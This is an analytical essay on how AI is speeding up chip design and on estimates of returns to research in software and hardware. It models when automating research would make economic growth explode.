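Making code easier to write could still help hardware indirectly. A new chip design is of little use until programmers adapt their software to it, so designs that resemble existing ones have an advantage. The Jalapeño chip gives programmers unusually detailed control over where data goes, which makes it harder to program. OpenAI uses AI to do much of that programming, and its engineers got three unfamiliar models running well on the chip within two months. If adapting software stays this fast, chip designers can try architectures that would once have been too much trouble to program.

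### AI agents in chip design

At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported that its models had improved one of the Jalapeño chip's multipliers by 56 percent over a human design, a multiply-add block by 21 percent, and an accumulator by 10 percent. The gains were smaller for larger parts of the chip, with the matrix units shrinking by 10 percent and the vector units by 8 percent. If these units filled 40 percent of the chip, which is an assumption, the savings would free about 4 percent of its area. At hardware's usual growth rate of 37 percent a year, that would equal about six weeks of progress.

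AI's effect on the schedule may have been larger. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Tom's Hardware) that going from first logic code to tape-out took nine months and would previously have taken 18 months to two years. But *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the team's first hires to tape-out, which is much closer to the old norm.

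AI was also only one reason the chip was developed so quickly. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip, it said its models had accelerated "parts of" the work, and it credited Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggested that Broadcom's habit of reusing circuits might have helped, though OpenAI later said that most of the logic was new. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so we don't know how much each factor contributed.

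AI helped most with the steps that resemble programming. OpenAI's engineers wrote more than half of Jalapeño's core in XLS, a tool for describing circuits in something close to ordinary code, and found that their models handled it well. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that layout still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers.

OpenAI has since applied the same approach to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that parts of the upcoming graphics chip improved by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this amounts to a year of ordinary design progress in under five months.

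If that pace continued, design work on those circuits would be about 2.4 times as fast as before. But some of the gain may come from inefficiencies that AMD's engineers had overlooked, and AI can remove those only once. Removing them would raise hardware quality without permanently speeding up its growth, whereas a spillover in the two-sector model keeps progress faster for as long as the software is better. OpenAI expects to find further improvements, so AMD's next few chips should help show whether the faster progress lasts.

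#### Verification

Verification suits language models because tests are code and a simulator can quickly check whether a circuit passes them. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collected the gains that design software makers and their customers reported over the year.

| Task | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Validating circuit code | Up to 50 times as fast | Synopsys |
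| One verification loop at Nvidia | Over 40 times as fast | Cadence |
| Verification effort | About 10-fold "in some areas" | Altera, a Cadence customer |
| From specification to verified code | 2 times as fast, up to 5 in select cases | Synopsys |
| Debugging | 25 to 40 percent in cycle time | Synopsys |
| Writing circuit code | 10 to 30 percent more productive | Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer |

The largest claimed gains are for narrow tasks, and the baselines differ. Synopsys claims a 50-fold gain in validation but usually only a twofold gain for the whole path from specification to verified code. If verification takes half of a project's time and becomes 40 times as fast, the whole project becomes less than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

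None of these figures comes from an independent test. Cadence's 40-fold gain, which would cut a five-week loop to less than a day, is partly a forecast. Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* reproduces the announcement, which describes what each Nvidia engineer "will" do with the agents.

Layout is harder to speed up. A Cadence director told Tom's Hardware that a single run of some layout tools takes days or weeks. Engineers can use a better AI model to choose runs more carefully, but each run takes just as long unless they also get faster computers or better tools.

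#### Designing whole chips

Some start-ups have let AI agents handle every step from specification to layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word description of a small processor. In 12 hours, it produced several complete layouts with performance similar to that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layouts used a 7-nanometre design kit that universities created for research, so no factory could manufacture them as they are. The first version reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Two months later, the team reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that a new version had built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours.

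Another start-up, Architect Labs, says two people specified its Redwood chip and AI did the logic design and verification, all in under two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that Redwood has never been manufactured. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, and the claim that it delivers 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer is a projection.

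Agents still fail at much of what chip engineers do. Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a difficult chip-design benchmark on which the best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, would like to be able to ask for a new graphics chip, go skiing for a couple of days and come back to find it finished. AI companies are now training models specifically for chip design. In September 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI on a chip-design model called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026).

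### Design or manufacturing?

Nearly all of this evidence is about design. How much it matters for hardware quality depends on whether better designs or better manufacturing processes drove past growth in computation per dollar.

Dally said at the Hot Chips conference in 2023 that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models had risen 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more powerful instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to skipping multiplications by zero. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for only 13 percent of the gain.

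This probably understates manufacturing's contribution. Nvidia's chips went from about 7 billion transistors to 80 billion over the same period, and many of the design improvements needed the extra transistors. The calculation also measures gains per chip, and newer chips cost much more. Computation per dollar, growing at a continuous rate of 37 percent (1.45-fold a year), rises only about 40-fold in ten years.

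The recent jump in performance per dollar also suggests that hardware quality can grow quickly without a new manufacturing process. The jump came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes with a refined version of the H100's process. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from design, pricing, and packaging two large pieces of silicon as one chip.

The factor of 16 from number formats is partly a spillover from software research. Engineers could build smaller multipliers because AI researchers had found that neural networks work well with 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers. This kind of spillover doesn't require AI engineers, but it can't continue for long, since the newest chips already use 4-bit numbers.

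There is much less evidence that AI speeds up research on manufacturing processes. Software does help calculate the patterns that a factory prints. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software made this calculation up to 40 times as fast by moving it to graphics chips, and a year later that generative AI had doubled that speed. Most of the total speedup came from using better hardware, so it is mainly an example of hardware advances helping chip production.

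New processes also require physical experiments with materials and machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will take over chip research later than software research, partly for this reason. Specialists at companies such as TSMC also pass much of what they know to one another within the company, so AI developers have little of it to train models on. If chip design speeds up but process research does not, designers will have to find their gains within a transistor budget that grows no faster than before.

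### How large is the spillover?

The evidence from Jalapeño and AMD makes a positive spillover into chip design likely, though most of it comes from companies that sell the AI. Nobody appears to have estimated φ_H from data on chip development. The calculation itself would be simple:

φ_H = ln(speed-up in hardware research) / ln(increase in software efficiency)

If software efficiency triples in a year and the same engineers then improve chips 12 percent faster, the spillover is ln(1.12) / ln(3), or about 0.1, the value in the earlier two-sector example. A 12 percent speedup would be hard to notice in a single project because schedules vary by months for other reasons.

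Past growth rates alone can't show how much better software speeds hardware research. If hardware research effort grows 7.4 percent a year, hardware growth of 37 percent is consistent with either no spillover and diminishing returns (β_H) of 0.2, or a spillover of 0.1 and a β_H of 0.5. In the second case, stronger diminishing returns cancel the extra help from software.

A controlled trial would be more informative. Several teams of engineers could design the same block for the same manufacturing process, some with a current AI model and some with one from a year earlier. The difference in how quickly the two groups reached a given level of performance and area would show how much the newer model helped. The two models should have been trained with similar amounts of compute, since otherwise part of the difference would come from spending on chips rather than from better software.

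OpenAI already runs a simpler test of this kind. It gives successive models the same budget of text to improve two small open-source processor cores, and its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores highest. No human engineers take part, so the test measures how well AI does the work by itself. Davidson and colleagues count work that AI does in place of people as automation, separately from direct spillovers. A study that counted the same gain under both would overstate the feedback between software and hardware.

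Economists would need to know how long each new manufacturing process took to develop, how many researchers worked on it and which AI tools they used. Chip makers have these records but rarely publish them.

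## Measuring the returns to research in each sector

Dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives the returns to research, r, only on a balanced growth path. Off that path, the one-sector equation implies a correction:

r = g_A / g_R + (yearly percentage change in g_A) / (β × g_R)

Here g_A is the growth rate of the technology and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Suppose software efficiency and research effort both grow 110 percent a year, but software's growth rate is rising by a tenth each year. If β is 1, the correction is 0.10 / 1.10, or 0.09, so the true r is 1.09 rather than 1. If β is 0.5, the true r is 1.18. If software's growth rate were falling by a tenth each year, the simple ratio would be too high by the same amounts.

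Cunningham and colleagues accept the simple ratio for AI because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth so far, though they don't expect the ratio to stay accurate if AI research starts to speed itself up. Ho and Whitfill also assume constant software progress in their estimates, but they consider the evidence for it quite weak. They suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have marked an acceleration.

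### The whole economy and Moore's law

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research.

For the US economy as a whole, the technology is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital can't explain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates from the same data that productivity grew 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and found a β of 3.1 when λ is 1, so r is about 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about 25 percent.

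Erdil and colleagues also fitted the full ideas production function to these data and, after excluding negative values of λ, estimated r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. But productivity and research effort rose almost in step, so the 66 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. The data don't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. The estimate of 0.32 therefore depends on assuming that research raises productivity, which there are good reasons to believe but which these data do little to support.

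#### Transistors

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows at a continuous rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with research spending by semiconductor companies and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from 1971 to 2014, again divided by wages. By 2014, maintaining the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew about 6.7 percent a year, so r is 35 / 6.7, or about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

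The 18-fold rise in research effort reflects weak diminishing returns because transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same 43 years, so each doubling made the next one only about 15 percent harder. In the whole economy, by contrast, a β of 3.1 means that each doubling of productivity makes the next one more than eight times as hard.

Transistor counts are an imperfect measure of the quality of AI chips. Over the decade that Nvidia's chief scientist described at Hot Chips, transistors per chip grew about 24 percent a year, while the speed of a single chip on AI models grew 69 percent a year. Computation per dollar grows about 37 percent a year. If research effort grew 7.4 percent a year, r would be 3.3 for transistors, 9.3 for speed and 5 for computation per dollar. The last figure matches the one for Moore's law only because computation per dollar happens to have grown at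 nearly the same rate as transistor counts in earlier decades.

The growth of research effort is harder to estimate. The 7.4 percent is the rate that makes r equal 5 when hardware grows 37 percent. It is close to what Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole semiconductor industry, but research on AI chips is a young field within that industry. Erdil and colleagues note that effort can grow much faster in a narrow, new field than in a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If research on AI chips had grown 20 percent a year, r would be 1.9 instead of 5. Erdil and colleagues also cite a critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argue that the results for Moore's law change a lot under other reasonable measures of effort.

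### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues found that the simple ratio failed most clearly for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent increases in computing speed, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the main platform where contributors try out changes to the program.

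Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of efficiency and got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

The correction formula accounts for the gap. With an r of 0.83, balanced growth would be 0.83 × 23, or 19 percent a year. Stockfish was growing much faster than that, so its growth rate should have been falling by about 17 percent a year. This gives a correction of −0.17 / (0.48 × 0.23), or about −1.6, which lowers the simple ratio from 2.4 to 0.8. A decade of data was too short for the simple ratio to be accurate, because even a small deviation from balanced growth would take nearly eight years to shrink by half.

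AI software should reach steady growth sooner because it grows faster. With growth of 110 percent a year and a β of 1, half of a small gap from steady growth closes in less than eight months. With a β of 0.3, it takes about two years. The simple ratio could still be wrong for AI, but slow adjustment probably wouldn't make it wrong by a factor of three.

The chess estimate has its own weakness. People may run more tests when the program seems close to improving. Testing would then rise with progress without having caused all of it.

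For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field. They measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject, and combined these figures with broad prior assumptions about λ and β. The SAT solvers in the table are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints.

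| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | r (90 percent interval) | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

Computer vision has the narrowest interval and is the closest of these fields to today's AI, but even its interval extends below 1. The agreement between its two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues chose prior assumptions that make steady growth the typical case, and the simple ratio is right exactly when growth is steady.

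The high figure for SAT solvers rests on particularly thin evidence. Erdil and colleagues took a statement in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

The central estimates of λ in these four fields run from 1.3 to 2.1. If these estimates were right, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the same problem in their estimates, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is about right even if the separate values are not.

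### AI laboratories

Ho and Whitfill also applied the method based on papers to language models. Their central estimate was above 1, as it was for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and for language models the whole 90 percent interval was above 1. Davidson and colleagues give the range of Ho and Whitfill's estimates as 1.2 to 1.8.

Papers are a poor measure of the work done inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also used data on OpenAI from the years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 130 percent a year and its staff about 85 percent, while software efficiency grew about 110 percent. Weighting compute at 0.67, their central figure, gives

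r = 110 / (0.67 × 130 + 0.33 × 85) = 110 / 115 = 0.96

With these growth rates, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range they use for that weight, whereas the estimates from papers put r clearly above 1.

Both approaches leave out useful research from outside the field or company being measured. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and owe much to work in computer vision. A count of papers on language excludes that work, and data on OpenAI exclude the academic research its staff read.

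Ho and Whitfill think that leaving out outside research probably makes the laboratory estimate too low, because staff and compute have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If half of the useful research came from outside and grew 50 percent a year, total effort would have grown about 83 percent a year, and r would be 1.3. But outside ideas may contribute little if nobody has shown that they work in the largest training runs.

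Leaving out compute, by contrast, raises the estimate of r. Eth and Davidson, for example, measure research effort by the number of human researchers, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains. At OpenAI, staff growth alone would give an r of 110 / 85, or 1.3, well above the 0.96 that results from including compute, which grew faster than staff.

### How fast software improves

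Uncertainty about software progress matters even more than uncertainty about research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year and list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. Gundlach and colleagues, who compared older and newer networks at different sizes, found gains of 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain. All three figures are for pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. For the entire process of building a model, including later training, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain and Ho (2026) a tenfold gain.

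| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, small runs | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, frontier runs | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Entire process | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho | Entire process | 10× | 2.1 |

Each r is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of 3. Doubling research effort eventually makes software 1.3 times as efficient if r is 0.37, and 4.3 times as efficient if r is 2.1.

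The staff count includes the many people laboratories employ to improve models after pre-training, so dividing only the pre-training gain by the growth of all research effort makes r too low. This is a reason to prefer the estimates for the entire process, although they are the hardest to check because little information is available on the compute used to train models since 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. If laboratories bought much of that data from outside suppliers, their spending on it should count as research effort. If that spending grew faster than the rest of research effort, the true r would be lower than the value in the table.

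The assumed tripling of research effort is also rough. Cunningham and colleagues base it on growth in staff and in the world's stock of chips, and leave out the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers. If that compute averaged 5 percent of research costs and grew 100-fold in a year, research effort would have grown 127 percent in log terms instead of 110 percent, and an r of 1 would fall to 0.86. They point out that the omission matters less for older data, because the threefold software estimate dates from 2024, before such use grew rapidly.

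Davidson and colleagues instead start with an r of 1 for software and infer that the number of researchers must have grown 110 percent a year. Their figures for software growth and researcher growth therefore aren't evidence that r is 1.

Epoch AI's figure for headcount growth, 140 percent a year, gives an r of 110 / 140, or 0.79, if both numbers are continuous rates. If 140 percent is instead an ordinary annual rate, headcount grew 2.4-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of 88 percent, and r is 1.26. The second reading fits better with the two- to threefold yearly growth in staff that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on which kind of rate the 140 percent is.

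### Counting spillovers twice

An r estimated with a model that omits spillovers already includes the help one sector gets from the other. Economists who then add a spillover to the model without lowering r count that help twice.

The following calculation illustrates the size of the error. It is not a published estimate. It takes growth of 110 percent in software and 37 percent in hardware, researcher growth of 110 and 7.4 percent, and the spillovers from the earlier example, 0.2 into software and 0.1 into hardware. With λ at 1, the balance equations give

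β_S = (110 + 0.2 × 37) / 110 = 1.07

β_H = (7.4 + 0.1 × 110) / 37 = 0.50

Without spillovers, the same data give a β of 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. Allowing for spillovers therefore lowers r from 1 to 0.94 in software and from 5 to 2 in hardware. The change is much larger in hardware because software grows so fast. Better software contributes 11 of the 18.4 percentage points that push hardware's growth rate up each year, more than hardware's own researchers do.

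Adding the spillovers but keeping the old βs would produce a model that doesn't match the data used to estimate it. Its balanced growth rates would be 130 percent for software and 102 percent for hardware, compared with 110 and 37 percent in the data.

The next table repeats the calculation for other spillovers. The 0.67 is the value that compute's share of research costs implies when λ is 1.

| Spillover into software | Spillover into hardware | r, software | r, hardware | Loop strength with old βs | Loop strength with new βs |
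|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The last row shows how serious the error can be. With the old βs, spillovers of 0.5 in each direction are enough for explosive growth, but with the new ones, the loop has only about an eighth of the strength needed for it.

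Data from a period of balanced growth with rising numbers of researchers can't show that research by people alone would lead to explosive growth, however strong the spillovers. On a balanced growth path, β_S × g_S equals the contribution from software's own researchers plus φ_S × g_H, so it must be larger than φ_S × g_H whenever the number of researchers is growing. The same is true for hardware. Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling the growth rates shows that β_S × β_H must be larger than φ_S × φ_H, so the loop between the two sectors is below the threshold for explosive growth. A prediction of explosive growth therefore has to come from something else, such as AI taking over some of the research.

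#### Old data on hardware

The correction for hardware assumes that chip researchers were getting help from software that improved 110 percent a year. But the estimate of 5 comes from data for 1971 to 2014, before language models existed. Chip design software also improved over those decades, but probably much more slowly. If it improved 20 percent a year and the spillover was still 0.1, β would be (6.7 + 0.1 × 20) / 35, or 0.25, and r would be 4.

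If the old β of 0.2 is right and modern AI software has only recently begun to help, hardware isn't on a balanced path, and its growth should be rising from 37 percent to about 50 percent within three years. Epoch AI's estimate of 40 percent for 2023 to 2025 has an interval from 31 to 51 percent, which is too wide to tell whether the rise has started.

#### Compute as research effort

Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI show the same problem. If hardware quality grows 37 percent a year, it accounts for 37 of the 130 percentage points of growth in the company's compute, and higher spending accounts for the other 93. Without better chips, research effort would have grown 0.67 × 93 + 0.33 × 85, or 90 percent a year. An economist who divided software growth by this figure would get an r of 1.2 instead of 0.96, because the contribution of better chips would be credited to researchers.

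The 0.96 figure avoids this error because research effort already includes the gains from better chips. Adding a spillover from hardware on top of effort growth of 115 percent would count those gains twice. A two-sector model therefore has to split the 115 percent into 90 percentage points from staff and spending and 25 from better chips.

### Whether the same returns apply to AI researchers

All these estimates are based on research done by people, often using growing amounts of compute. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single measure of effort. This assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AI systems as for people.

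One reason to doubt the assumption is that automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude in a short time. Jones wrote the model for an economy in which research effort and productivity grow a few percent a year, and even at AI companies, effort has only about tripled each year. The effect of a sudden jump depends on λ as well as r. If research effort rose 100-fold, progress would become 100 times as fast with a λ of 1, but only six times as fast with the λ of 0.39 from the chess data. Both cases can have the same r, so an accurate estimate of r would not show which is right.

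The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that enough researchers could improve software by any amount in five minutes, but in practice some experiments have to finish before others can begin. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits the effect of extra research effort. His version avoids the absurd result, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

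Other differences could make returns higher for AI than for people. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field expands quickly, the newest researchers may be less productive than those already there. If headcount grew 110 percent a year while average quality fell 10 percent, effective research effort grew only 100 percent, and r would be 1.1 instead of 1. Copies of an AI system would not have this problem, since they are all equally capable.

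Ord and Tadepalli object that the standard model makes AI researchers more numerous but not smarter, and this objection applies to these estimates too. Ho and Whitfill point out that correcting for it could move r in either direction. If a smarter researcher is worth many ordinary ones, returns could be much higher than estimated. But AI systems' intelligence has probably grown more slowly than their effective compute, so measuring technology by intelligence would lower r.

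## What changes when AI does part of the research

Davidson and colleagues put estimates of the returns to research into a model of a whole economy to work out how much of the work AI would have to take over before growth explodes. The model's three research sectors are software, hardware, and general research, which improves the technology that the rest of the economy uses.

| Part of the economy | What it uses | What it produces |
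|---|---|---|
| Software research | People and AI labour | Higher software efficiency (S) |
| Hardware research | People and AI labour | Higher hardware quality (H) |
| General research | People and AI labour | Better general technology (A) |
| Goods production | People, AI labour, capital and general technology | Output (Y) |
| Investment | A fixed share of output | More capital and more compute |

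AI labour is software efficiency times compute. It therefore grows when algorithms improve, when chips improve and when companies buy more chips.

### Tasks and AI labour

Each sector's work consists of many tasks, and AI does a fraction f of them, called the automated share. Suppose software research has ten equally important tasks and AI does two. Doubling AI labour doubles the work done on those two and leaves the other eight unchanged. The model takes a geometric average of the ten, so research effort rises by 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.15). In general,

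research effort = people^(1−f) × AI labour^f

In this equation, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, 1 percent more AI labour always raises research effort by f percent. If f is 0.2, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises effort 16-fold, and another millionfold increase raises it 16-fold again. The equation makes the strong assumption that the tasks left to people slow the gains but never cap them.

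The automated share is fixed here, so the calculation shows whether growth would explode if AI never learned to do another task. In Tadepalli's model, the share rises as AI improves. Each 1 percent improvement in AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a constant percentage. If that percentage were 0.5, a fourfold improvement in AI would cut the human share from 80 to 40 percent of tasks, and another fourfold improvement would cut it to 20 percent.

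### How automation links software and hardware

In their main application, Davidson and colleagues set all direct spillovers to zero. The two sectors still speed each other up, because both technologies increase the supply of AI labour.

A 1 percent rise in hardware quality provides 1 percent more AI labour. This adds f percent to research effort in software and speeds up software progress by λ × f percent. So if λ is 1, automating a fifth of software research (f = 0.2) has the same effect as a direct spillover of 0.2 from hardware. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 had already written equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law.

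Automation also lets each technology speed up its own progress, which direct spillovers between sectors don't do. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks in both sectors, and returns to research are 1 for software and 5 for hardware, the feedback matrix is

| | From software | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Into software | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Into hardware | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each entry is the receiving sector's automated share times its returns to research. The two entries in a row are equal because AI labour depends on the product of software and hardware, so a 1 percent improvement in either increases AI labour by the same amount.

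The largest eigenvalue is 0.6, which is below the threshold for explosive growth, but automation still speeds up growth considerably. Suppose the number of human researchers grows 10 percent a year in both sectors and spending on chips is constant. Without automation, software would grow 10 percent a year and hardware 50 percent. Automating a tenth of the tasks eventually raises these rates to 22.5 and 112.5 percent.

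### Output that pays for more AI

The economic feedback loop starts with goods production. In the model, labour earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, so

output = A × (effective labour)^0.6 × capital^0.4

Effective labour combines people and AI the same way research effort does. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in goods production, and AI labour rises by 10 percent. Effective labour then rises by about 2 percent and output by about 1.2 percent. The economy invests part of the extra output in buildings and machines, which raise output further, until the total gain reaches 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 percent. Companies then buy 2 percent more chips, AI labour rises by another 2 percent, and the process repeats with smaller gains each time.

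General research affects AI through the same route. A 1 percent improvement in general technology raises output by 1 percent at first and by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 percent, once capital has adjusted. Chip spending rises by the same 1.67 percent.

Output can stand for a country's GDP or, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, for the revenue of one AI company, which buys more chips as its models improve and its sales grow. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening, and cite AI companies' revenue growing about threefold a year. For now, though, investors supply much of the money these companies spend, so chip purchases depend heavily on what investors expect AI to earn. The model leaves this out by assuming that chip spending is a fixed share of output.

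Cunningham and colleagues also include a feedback loop that doesn't need research. In their model, higher output pays for larger training runs, which produce more capable AI, which raises output further. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, count extra chips only as additional AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated whether their version would be explosive, because doing so requires five more elasticities. One of these is the effect of AI capabilities on GDP, for which they found little direct evidence.

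### The condition for explosive growth

Every feedback loop in the model passes through AI labour, so their strengths simply add up. If AI labour grows one percentage point faster, then in the long run

- software efficiency grows f_S × r_S points faster,
- hardware quality grows f_H × r_H points faster, and
- output, and with it chip spending, grows f_Y + f_A × r_A / 0.6 points faster.

The subscript A stands for general research and Y for goods production. The growth rate of AI labour is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, hardware quality and chip spending. If the extra growth in these three adds up to more than the original point, growth explodes. The condition is therefore

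f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / 0.6 > 1

The term for goods production has no r because it involves no search for new ideas. It would be 0.6 × f_Y if capital stayed fixed, but capital growth cancels the 0.6. The general research term is divided by 0.6 for the same reason.

When the sum is below 1, the economy settles into steady growth. When the sum is above 1, the economy reaches infinite size in finite time. Proving this is harder than proving that growth keeps accelerating. Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in the proof of one such result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes a simpler proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced.

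Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A > 1

| AI does tasks in | Sum if AI did every task there | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
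| Goods production only | 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | not possible |

For example, if the automated share f is the same everywhere, the condition is 7.53 × f > 1, so f must be above about 13 percent.

The automated shares can differ between sectors. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, while remaining weak at messier work. Davidson and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which AI does all the software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 1.33. Software research reaches the threshold by itself, and hardware research contributes about three quarters of the remaining 0.33.

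#### Growth below the threshold

Growth rises steeply before it becomes explosive. The next table assumes that the number of people in each sector grows 1 percent a year and that AI does the same share of tasks in each.

| Automated share | Long-run output growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 65% |
| 13.3% and above | explosive |

Output growth doubles at an automated share of about 7 percent in this example. Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure, 8 percent, in their column for VoxEU, an economics website. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few percentage points before the threshold, so a small error in measuring f could lead economists to predict unusually fast growth instead of an explosion, or the reverse.

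### Why hardware matters so much

Hardware research accounts for 5 of the 7.53 points in the sum, about two thirds. A lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes chips 5 percent better but software only 1 percent better. Better chips increase the supply of AI labour in every sector.

According to the VoxEU column, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods. The condition in the paper gives a ratio of five. The ratio between hardware and general research is 5 / 0.53, or about 9.4, so the column's figure may come from that comparison instead.

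Hardware's advantage takes years to appear. The next table shows how much better each technology becomes after a permanent 1 percent increase in research effort. The calculations start from recent growth rates of 110 percent for software and 37 percent for hardware, and set λ equal to 1.

| Time since the increase | Gain in software | Gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
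| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Software gains more than hardware for almost three years, and hardware takes more than nine years to reach half its eventual gain. In the model, automating 20 percent of hardware research would be enough to cause an explosion, but the acceleration would be hard to notice for the first few years.

In practice it could take even longer, because new chip designs need factories and equipment. Davidson and colleagues noted that their 2025 version left out construction time and the cost of adding capital quickly.

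#### How much depends on one estimate

The value of 5 for hardware comes from Moore's law, and Davidson and colleagues apply it to AI chips. If the true value were 1, the same as for software, the condition for automating software and hardware research would be 2 × f > 1, and the threshold would rise from 17 to 50 percent. With the same automated share in all four parts of the economy, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent. If research effort on AI chips has grown 20 percent a year instead of the assumed 7.4 percent, the hardware value is about 1.9 and the threshold for software and hardware research is about 35 percent.

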